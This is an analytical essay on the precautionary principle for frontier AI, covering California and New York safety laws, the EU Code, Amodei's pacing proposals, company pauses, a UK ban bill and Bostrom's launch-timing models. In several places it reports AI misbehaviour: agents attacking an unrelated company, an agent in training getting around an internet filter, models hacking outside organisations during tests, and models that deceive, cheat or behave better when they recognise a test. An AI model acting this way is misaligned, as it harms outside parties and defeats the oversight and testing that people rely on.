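SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for limiting catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety for models, so a company whose framework tolerated a large risk could take that risk without breaking this law.

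The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law. The main difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

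Alan Randall argues that weak evidence can justify a remedy that produces more evidence, which is a good defence of both laws. Publishing a plan is a small burden compared with delaying a model, and legislators could use incident reports to judge whether they need to do more. But the reports are useful only if companies are candid. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and has another that it actually uses. He suspects that a determined company could easily game any required report.

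SB 53 is also biased against continuing harms because it counts only large single events. The law defines a catastrophe as one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. If criminals used a model in ten separate attacks that each killed 30 people, 300 people would die without any attack reaching the threshold for deaths.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control that companies promise under the White House accord. They monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that faults are fixed. The accord is not a law and does not specify a common auditor or a testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism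 and police yourselves." None of the four layers includes a level of risk at which a company has to stop.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Code is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act, though following it is not conclusive evidence that they have met them. Unlike most AI rules, the Code names the precautionary principle. Signatories recognise the principle's "important role", particularly where data are too scarce or poor to assess a risk completely.

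The Code concludes from this only that companies should consider current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. This relaxes the knowledge condition. For example, a company whose models have improved at biology with each version cannot leave biological weapons off its list of risks just because none of its models can yet help someone make one.

The commitments in the body of the Code are much stricter than its statement about precaution. Signatories must define levels of risk by what a model can do and add a safety margin. They may develop, sell or use the model only if the risk is acceptable. If it is not, they must add safeguards and assess the model again, and may have to keep it off the market or withdraw it. Before releasing a model, they send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which it would no longer hold.

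A margin of safety is one of Richard Stewart's four versions of precaution. Toxicologists have a customary figure for theirs, but Samwald and colleagues require only that the margin be "appropriate" and allow for problems such as tests that don't reveal everything a model can do. The size of the margin can determine whether a company goes ahead with a model. Suppose a model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the company treats 100 as dangerous. If the company allows for real ability 30% higher than the score, it treats the score as 78 and goes ahead. If it allows for 70%, it treats the score as 102 and holds the model back.

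The company chooses the margin and the levels of risk, makes the first judgement about whether the risk is acceptable, and has to justify going ahead. Under the AI Act, European officials who disagree can order it to add safeguards only if their own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". This resembles the two-stage burden in German law, but in the opposite order.

Samwald and colleagues consider lost benefits in choosing safeguards. They encourage methods that make a model less useful for biological weapons without unduly weakening it for medicine. But the test of whether a risk is acceptable covers only the dangers of going ahead. A company that held back a model useful to hospitals would not have to consider the patients who went without it.

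### Amodei's case for a slower pace

In September, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because, in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked a company unrelated to their task. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. "Pacing", also the theme of an open letter in July, would give companies time to make their models safe and outsiders time to check, without halting training.

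Amodei's argument is about option value. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks researchers would now learn something by waiting, because current models sometimes deceive people and cheat. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk.

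Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the five principles for legislation in his November essay. Frontier companies would assess the risks each time they started to train a new model or use it internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. All frontier companies would have to accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Finally, regulators could block a model that passed a capability threshold unless its safety had improved to match. The essay gives no figures for those thresholds, which Amodei would leave to a qualified agency.

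This is a strong form of the principle that applies only above the threshold. It avoids one of Sunstein's objections, because small or speculative risks below the threshold do not trigger restrictions. It also leaves the hardest question, how much safety is enough, to officials who have not yet been appointed.

Anthropic voluntarily adopted a much shorter waiting period of 14 days. Häggström (2026) calls this wholly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that once AI can improve itself, it might be only six model generations away from critical levels of ability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, far less than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. The proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to about 12 to 18 months, much closer to that target. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could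 keep using older models during each wait.

Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop rather than slow down a little. Slowing down still helps if the driver can see the edge in time to brake, and Amodei's case depends on researchers getting that kind of warning from the models they study. If the first clear sign of danger would be the disaster itself, Häggström's argument for stopping is stronger.

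### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

OpenAI held back its own work several times in 2026. In August, after the July attack, it paused the final stage of training for models it planned to release. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI began a second, wider pause in September, after an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that this pause covered all other training, testing and running of the most capable models with access to tools. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

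At the end of September, OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's ability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was postponing the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. The company was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved, and building more secure computing clusters. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the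 general release of new advanced models.

| | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | An agent got around an internet filter | Training, testing and running top models with tools | Open-ended | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | The start of training for the next model | At least six weeks | Satisfaction with progress on safety and security |

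Anthropic's delay is the clearer example of precaution, because by Amodei's account no particular incident prompted it. OpenAI's pauses were partly ordinary prevention and repair, since its agents had just escaped their restrictions. But the contrast is not sharp, because Anthropic's models had also hacked outside organisations during tests earlier in the year. Both companies left the condition for resuming to their own judgement. Amodei said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). An outsider could not use that condition to show that the company had resumed too soon.

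A company that pauses alone loses some of its lead over its rivals. According to Mathur, Amodei called six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies, and American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic were three months ahead of an American rival, the delay would use up almost half of that lead, and between about 12% and 23% of its lead over China. Anthropic had also floated its shares on 19 November, so it now has outside shareholders to satisfy. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments, without making them permanent commitments, and says that the industry cannot rely on self-regulation. The pauses show that companies will accept some delay for safety, but pressure from competitors and shareholders makes it unlikely that any of them would wait for years while its rivals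 carried on.

### Two proposals for a ban

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It would not cover AI that falls short of superintelligence, so it would permit most medical and commercial uses.

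The British bill is far more detailed. ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted it, defines a superintelligent system as one that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards such a system could face life imprisonment. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

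The ban would affect ordinary AI companies because it also covers work that makes superintelligence easier to build. The bill lists four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. It would be an offence to deliberately make an AI system materially better at doing any of these without human direction, even if the work was meant to produce benefits. A security firm could break the law by training a model to break into computer systems by itself, even to find weak points before criminals did. The bill would also ban developing AI that carries out AI research largely on its own.

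One part of the bill is more balanced. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions for AI developers generally, after giving Parliament a "precautionary assessment" that they would have to review at least every six months. The assessment would describe the dangers, explain how each precaution reduces them, and give evidence that the precautions are adequate but no stricter than the dangers require. The limit on strictness resembles Steel's efficiency test. But the assessment does not cover the ban itself, and ministers would not have to compare the precautions with the benefits people would lose.

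Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the bill, argued in PoliticsHome that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence built with methods like today's. If he is right, the need to prevent a near-certain disaster justifies a ban without the precautionary principle. The principle matters for people who think he may be wrong. The British government said, in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that there was considerable uncertainty about superintelligence but that people must take the possibility seriously. This accepts the reasoning of the principle's weak form without committing the government to a remedy.

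The bill is unlikely to become law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* says Parliament very rarely passes bills introduced by individual members, because it gives these bills little time. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) says they usually have little chance without government support. A ban in Britain alone would also do little about a system built in California or Beijing. To address this, ControlAI's proposal would require ministers to seek a worldwide ban.

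### Whether any evidence could lift a ban

The British bill contains no procedure for lifting the ban, so unless Parliament repealed the law, a developer with excellent evidence of safety would have nobody to submit it to. The bill also counts a system as superintelligent if its abilities would let it do serious damage, even if researchers had shown that it never would.

People could in principle meet the condition in the Statement on Superintelligence, but testing, the most obvious way to do so, has limits. If researchers run a system *n* times without a failure, they can be 95% confident only that the chance of failure is below about 3/*n* per run. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about three million failure-free runs. Smaller tests can easily miss rare failures. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three outside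 organisations. If each attack came from a single run, a sample of 10,000 of those runs would have had about an 80% chance of including none of the attacks.

Those calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, but a capable system might recognise a test and behave better than usual. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that Amodei wants better testing for a similar reason, along with more research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Interpretability could let researchers detect that a system was only pretending to cooperate before it misbehaved, but current methods are limited. Samwald and colleagues also mention techniques that would give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, though nobody has yet produced such a guarantee for a frontier model.

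Researchers also cannot test a superintelligence that nobody may build. This is the regress of precaution that Harris and Holm described. The Statement on Superintelligence partly avoids it, since researchers could still study weaker systems and see whether their methods of control kept working as the systems improved. But a method that worked on every weaker system might still fail on a superintelligence. The British bill would restrict even this research if it involved making models better at the listed skills.

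Even if scientists agreed that the chance of losing control was below 1%, they could disagree about whether that was safe enough. Some would think it was, while others would point out that a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to an expected 80 million deaths. The statement calls for a consensus that development will be safe, but it doesn't resolve this disagreement because it sets no acceptable level of risk. Public support is a separate test of consent, since people could reasonably refuse a risk that experts considered small. Anyone who wants a temporary ban needs to say what level of risk would end it, or it could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

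Amodei, who supports continued development, opposes a pause partly because he thinks AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or why he expects he would notice if it were false. Amodei also does not say how much evidence of danger would make his company stop, just as supporters of the proposed ban do not say how much evidence of safety would end it.

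### Whether international law already requires regulation

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in four steps that governments have a legal duty to regulate AI even without a new treaty.

1. AI might cause human extinction. Experts disagree about the probability, but generally accept that it is above zero.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it now covers threats to humanity's existence as well as environmental damage.
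3. The human right to life obliges governments to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.
4. Governments must therefore act to reduce the risk from AI, and cannot cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

The second step is the most doubtful. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's legal scope. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to decide whether it was a general principle of international law when the European Communities relied on it to defend a ban on hormone-treated beef. In 2011 judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, but they were considering seabed mining. The United States, where much of the most advanced AI is developed, has long resisted treating precaution as a binding principle.

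The first step sets a very low knowledge condition, so Manson's old objection applies. If any probability above zero triggered the duty, it would also cover the risk that regulation itself causes a catastrophe, for example by letting a reckless government build superintelligence first. The right to life does not clearly support so low a threshold either, since human rights bodies usually look for a reasonably foreseeable threat.

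A better argument would rely on the evidence that the risk is substantial, but Druzin and colleagues are careless with that evidence. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war, and write that "these respondents" put the odds of extinction at 10% or higher. That figure seems to come from a different survey by the research group AI Impacts. About half of its respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, and the median answer was 5%. Even 5% is far above zero, so correcting the mistake barely weakens the argument.

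Even if all four steps are sound, governments are still free to choose the remedy. A government could claim that a disclosure law like California's fulfils its duty. It could even claim that the right to life counts against a long ban, because AI might help doctors save people who are already ill. The argument is therefore much stronger against a government that does nothing than in favor of any particular rule.

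### The case against precaution for AI

Two American think tanks have sharply criticized precaution for AI. In 2019 Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) listed ten ways they thought it would hold AI back. They argued that restricting AI because of speculative harms would make it slower and more expensive to develop, reduce economic growth and weaken national security. They instead proposed a version of the innovation principle, arguing that governments should generally let new technologies go ahead and add safeguards where problems call for them, because most new technologies do good and their risks are usually modest and reversible. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) blames excessive caution for holding back nuclear power and warns against treating AI the same way.

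Castro and McLaughlin's starting point is reasonable for most AI products. If an AI system that schedules deliveries works badly, the company can switch it off. But allowing all technologies can do more harm than good even when most of them are harmless. If 999 out of 1,000 technologies each bring a benefit of 1 and the last does damage of 5,000, allowing all of them leads to a net loss of 4,001. The argument from past experience therefore fails if frontier AI has even a small chance of being much worse than earlier technologies. It is also weaker for models with published weights, because nobody can recall them.

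Pethokoukis's comparison is more persuasive where caution has let a known harm continue, as when Germany closed nuclear reactors while coal-fired power stations kept polluting the air. Whether AI is similar depends on which continuing harms it would reduce and how soon.

The criticism also applies to some of these instruments much more than to others. It is a serious objection to the British bill, under which benefits are no defence, but it barely applies to SB 53, which lets a company release its model as soon as it has published the required documents. The critics do have a point about every instrument in the first table, even the mildest, because none of them seems to require anyone to estimate what people lose while a company waits.

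## The argument that delaying advanced AI costs lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to estimate what people lose while they wait for advanced AI. The continuing harm in his argument is death from ageing and disease, which he says will kill everyone now alive unless somebody finds a cure. He argues that superintelligence could find one, and that people might therefore reasonably accept a high risk of catastrophe to get it soon.

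### Surgery for a fatal condition

Some AI researchers, including Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Russell, have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease has only a small chance of dying on any given day, but the risk adds up over time. An operation might kill him at once or give him many more years. He can wait for a better surgeon, but he might die first. In the terms of Bostrom's 2014 book, the disease is a state risk and the operation is a step risk.

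Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations to later work. He also sets aside questions such as whether AI systems have moral status.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and someone who kept that chance forever would live about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the probability that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

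(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

The 97% figure cannot justify a launch by itself. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter pointed out that killing 97% of people for certain, so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years, would have the same effect on average life expectancy. Hardly anyone would accept that. Bostrom reasonably replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, because it leaves out fairness and the falling value of extra years.

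### How long to wait

Few people want to rule out superintelligence forever. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose an indefinite ban, seem to favour building it eventually. Bostrom therefore asks when to launch it.

In his timing model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying now (1/40), *m*₁ the chance after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *k* the rate of safety progress (about 0.105 if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year). Setting the gain from a little more waiting equal to the loss, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

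(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *k*).

With these figures, that is about 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is only eight months.

Both very fast and very slow progress in safety work favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50%, people should wait 9.4 years if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, but only 1.7 years if it removes 90%, because the work is soon done. If it removes 1%, they should launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little. At that rate, however, a regulator following the prohibition version of the precautionary principle would never allow a launch.

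Bostrom then adds three complications. The first is a discount rate, which gives less weight to years further in the future. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18, so the highest tolerable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97% to 44%. He then supposes life after a successful launch would be twice as good, which favours launching sooner. Finally, he allows each extra year to matter less than the one before. This is more realistic than valuing all years equally, because few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining lifespan or die immediately.

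The table adds these complications one at a time, with safety work removing 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| What the model includes | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% | Risk at launch after starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Plus a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Plus life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 25% |
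| Plus diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21% |

If the chance that launching kills everyone starts at 5%, people should launch immediately in all four versions. If it starts at 50%, they should wait for years, but still launch before it falls below 15%.

### A year of deaths against the risk of extinction

Simple arithmetic gives a rough check without a model. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population of some 8.2 billion. If superintelligence would end all death as soon as people launched it, 62 million people would die during a year's delay, while extinction would kill 8.2 billion. By the same reasoning as in the formula for studying a risky remedy, the delay would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

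The larger the risk of extinction, the easier it is to justify a year's delay. If the risk is 50%, safety researchers need to remove only 1.5% of it in that year. If it is 10%, they need to remove 7.5% of it, and if it is 1%, they need to remove 75%. These figures assume that superintelligence would end all death at once, which is the most favourable possible assumption about its benefits. If it prevented only a tenth of deaths, cutting the risk by 0.075 percentage points would be enough.

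Counting life-years may lower the threshold further, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old, whereas extinction would kill children too. If better medicine gave each person it saved another ten years on average, a year's delay would lose 620 million life-years and extinction would lose about 328 billion, so the threshold would fall to about 0.19 percentage points. But if superintelligence ended ageing, an 80-year-old who died during the delay would lose about 1,400 years, as much as a child would, and the threshold would return to about 0.75 percentage points.

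The check also shows that Bostrom's timing model overstates how many people would die during a year's delay, giving about 200 million instead of 62 million. He assumes everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year because that produces an average of 40 more years of life. The world's actual death rate is less than a third of that, because most people are fairly young and will die decades from now.

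This makes a large difference to short delays. With a death rate of 0.75%, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, not 19%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, reaching that point takes more than 11 years instead of eight months. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best wait would be somewhat shorter, perhaps ten years, but still much longer than Bostrom's figure.

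### A short pause at the end

Safety research will probably not progress at a constant rate. Researchers can study only weaker systems until developers build a superintelligent one. They can then test it and perhaps use it to help with the research, but progress will slow again once they have solved the easier problems. Bostrom's later models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* therefore divide the wait into the time before developers have a system ready and a deliberate pause before they fully deploy it.

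In one scenario, developers need five more years to build the system, during which safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. Once the system exists, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, and 5% after that. The best pause lasts 1.3 years if the risk today is 50%, which cuts the remaining risk by almost half, and about nine months if the risk today is 20%.

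When Bostrom also lets people choose the speed of development, he finds that they should often hurry. In the same scenario, with a 50% risk today, they should skip the five years if they can and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The case for pausing late is stronger than the case for hurrying first. In this scenario, skipping the five years raises the risk at launch from about 20% to about 26%. With Bostrom's death rate, about 72% of people now alive could expect to survive until after the launch if developers hurried, and 68% if they did not. With the actual death rate, the figures are 73% and 76%, so hurrying would leave fewer survivors. Bostrom also counts the benefit of a better life arriving sooner, which at his discount rate makes the two choices roughly equal. The case for hurrying depends so heavily on the assumed death rate that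 it is a weak reason to risk everybody's life.

Bostrom also considers using safety tests to decide when to launch, instead of fixing a date. People would launch sooner if the system kept passing and wait longer if it kept failing. In the five-year scenario, if people do not know how dangerous the system is, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. He points out that this works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result. His model doesn't include a system that behaves well only because it has recognised the test.

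### Priority to the worse off

The best launch date differs from person to person. An 85-year-old with cancer may have no chance of surviving without an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for a safer system. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom therefore argues that prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, should generally favour an earlier launch than the average life expectancy suggests, though he does not calculate how much earlier.

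Whether an early launch is fair depends on who counts as worse off. If a person who has lived 70 years has already had a full life, the young have the stronger claim, and an early launch endangers them for the benefit of the old. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people are often ill and lonely. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not settle whether they may expose children to a risk of death to prolong their own lives.

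### Future generations and economic growth

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom reached a very different conclusion by counting everyone who might live if humanity spread through space. He argued that, on this view, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If civilisation could last for a billion years, a 10-million-year delay would lose about 1% of that time, the same expected loss as a 1% chance of extinction. A one-year delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point, compared with 0.75 points when only people now alive count.

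The two papers are consistent, because Bostrom accepted in 2003 that delay is very bad for existing people. They differ in whose interests they count. Someone who gives even a little weight to the vast number of possible future people will usually agree more with the earlier paper, unless she limits how much their numbers can matter.

The economist Charles Jones looked at a different trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, AI makes people richer but carries a constant chance of extinction for each year they use it, and a planner chooses when to stop. The best time to stop depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

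Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and people initially value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. If doubling consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing, they should use AI for 40 years, which would make them about 55 times richer but carry about a 33% risk of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster (a relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after about four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%, because as they get richer, more consumption adds little to their wellbeing and they still have a great deal to lose by dying.

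Jones found that people should accept a much larger total risk if AI also lowers death rates, because extra years of life do not lose value in the way that extra income does. Someone who cared only about the expected length of her life would accept up to a 50% chance of death to double it, however rich she already was. The argument for taking large risks therefore depends much more on medical advances than on economic growth.

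### Barnett's case against a long pause

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that long delays are bad for people alive today and may be hard to end. In 2023, he was uncertain about a brief pause and argued mostly against an indefinite one. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

Barnett described three ways governments could delay advanced AI for a long time. They could ban it outright. They could keep extending a temporary pause, as Germany did after Fukushima, when a three-month nuclear moratorium became part of a permanent phase-out. Or they could make the rules so strict that hardly anyone could comply. Barnett doubted that developers could prove a system safe within decades, since it might be hiding its intentions. Some pauses have ended quickly, however, such as the moratorium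 that biologists adopted in 1974 on combining DNA from different organisms.

Bostrom suggests two further reasons why a pause might never end. People tend to put off frightening things, like a swimmer who keeps delaying getting into cold water. And the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, as may their successors when those decades are over. Bostrom's own model does not have this flaw, because each year of safety work lowers the risk and shortens the remaining wait. A forum commenter misunderstood this and argued that people who should wait three years today would be told the same thing next year.

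Even a modest chance of a very long pause can greatly increase the expected number of deaths. If superintelligence would end all death, a two-year pause would lead to the deaths of about 1.5% of the population. If the pause also had a 10% chance of lasting 50 years, its expected length would be 6.8 years and the expected deaths would rise to about 5% of the population. The pause would then have to lower the risk of extinction by about 5 percentage points, rather than 1.5, to prevent as many expected deaths as it caused. But a longer pause would also give researchers more time to make AI safe, and the added safety would offset some of the extra deaths.

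Who imposes the pause also matters. Bostrom worries least about a leading developer using up its lead to work on safety, as Anthropic would with its six-week delay, because the pause ends when a rival catches up. He thinks a government moratorium is more likely to last too long, and an international ban more likely still, because development could not continue anywhere else. A pause might also push the work into military or secret programmes. Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

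Barnett also objected that a long pause would be hard to enforce. He estimated in 2023 that it might eventually be possible to train a human-level system with 10²⁴ computing operations, which then cost about $1 million. The price of computing was halving every two or three years, so even a ban that made chips 11 times more expensive might lose its effect within a decade. Better algorithms would make evasion even easier. He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. One reply is that governments would abandon the pause before accepting such surveillance. This makes a police state less likely, but supporters of a pause then cannot count on it lasting several decades.

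Barnett has also questioned the use of *Astronomical Waste* to justify delay. He argues that an asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation, whereas AI systems that replaced people might build a flourishing one of their own. If so, human extinction would be a disaster for those who died but would not destroy all future value. He thinks people who put the risk of extinction below about 15% have good personal reasons to want AI sooner, and that delay makes sense for those who put it above 50%.

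Barnett's point about asteroids is correct, but it weakens the case for caution less than he suggests. Suppose an AI civilisation had a 90% chance of being as valuable as a human one and a 10% chance of being worthless, perhaps because its members felt nothing. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would still justify a delay of about a million years. He replies that an AI civilisation might also be better than ours. But that would remove the expected loss only if the chance of a better civilisation fully made up for the chance of a worse one, and nobody has shown that it does.

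### Medicine, consent and posterity

Bostrom's life expectancy of 1,400 years is the most speculative number in his argument. He calls it conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents or allow people to live even longer. But nobody has reversed ageing in people, and a very intelligent system might still need years of trials to learn how. Everyone would also need access to the treatment. If only billionaires got it, a possibility one commenter raised, average life expectancy would hardly rise, while everyone else would share the danger.

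Several commenters objected that Bostrom mainly compares superintelligence with present death rates, although biologists using narrower AI systems might slow ageing first. He does consider this possibility, and finds that it would justify a longer pause. If the system is ready today and the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, but it rises to 6.3 years if death rates before launch fall to the level of a healthy 20-year-old, or 14.9 with a lower discount rate. He also says that a foreseeable breakthrough could justify waiting 50 years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so readers cannot tell how far it should change his main results.

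In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accepts that a safe superintelligence would have excellent prospects of extending life. His main objections are moral. He complains that Bostrom does not mention consent, and argues that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before risking everyone's life. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a heart patient risks only his own life. When another critic, Jan Kulveit, made a similar point on the forum, Bostrom answered that analysing the trade-offs is useful whoever makes the decision. That is true, but showing that something would benefit people on average does not give anyone the right to impose it on them.

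Häggström also thinks most people would be baffled by the idea of accepting a large risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life, because many of them care about their children and about what happens after everyone now alive has died. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours delay and concern for elderly parents counts against it, so the two may roughly cancel out. Häggström points out that this reply covers only relatives who are already alive.

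The forum critic habryka offered a good test of whether future generations matter. Suppose everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. If only the wellbeing of existing people counted, this would be no great loss, yet he was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom replied that governments in practice spend far more on current citizens than on people in the distant future. They can both be right, because people may care much more about the living and still be unwilling to risk ending humanity to benefit them.

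### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

The next table shows the highest tolerable risk when the only choices are launching now and never launching. Each row changes one assumption in Bostrom's simple model. The 97% and 33% figures are his, and the others come from the same kind of calculation.

| Assumption | Highest tolerable risk |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets 1,400 years if the launch succeeds | 97% |
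| Failure brings 1,400 years as bad as ordinary life is good, instead of death | 49% |
| People value humanity's survival as much as 1,400 years of their own lives | 49% |
| People discount future years at 3% | 44% |
| Success adds only 20 years | 33% |
| There is a 1% chance of getting 1,400 years and otherwise no benefit | 25% |

The tolerable risk stays high even under pessimistic assumptions if the only alternative is never to launch advanced AI. Bostrom's argument is therefore strong against a permanent ban, at least for people who care mostly about those now alive. It is weaker against the British bill's supporters if they value future generations as highly as Bostrom did in 2003.

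The argument for launching soon is much more sensitive to its assumptions. A commenter rebuilt Bostrom's timing model and calculated what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. People could still expect to live about 1,000 years on average, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Using the actual death rate lengthens the wait by almost as much, even if people give up nothing for future generations.

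## Harm that continues while AI goes unregulated

Bostrom and Barnett treat AI as a remedy that caution delays. AI can also cause harm itself, as asbestos did, and a government that waits to regulate it lets that harm continue. In that case, the argument from inaction supports regulation.

### Harms with known causes

Intimate deepfakes are AI-generated sexual images of real people who did not agree to them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a government-commissioned review by more than 100 experts, describes such images, scams and blackmail as well-documented harms, though there is little systematic data on how common they are. The cause of the harm from deepfakes is known, so ordinary prevention is enough. Legislators can punish people who publish the images and require websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request, as a 2025 American law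 does. Developers can also filter their training data so that a model never learns to produce sexual images of children.

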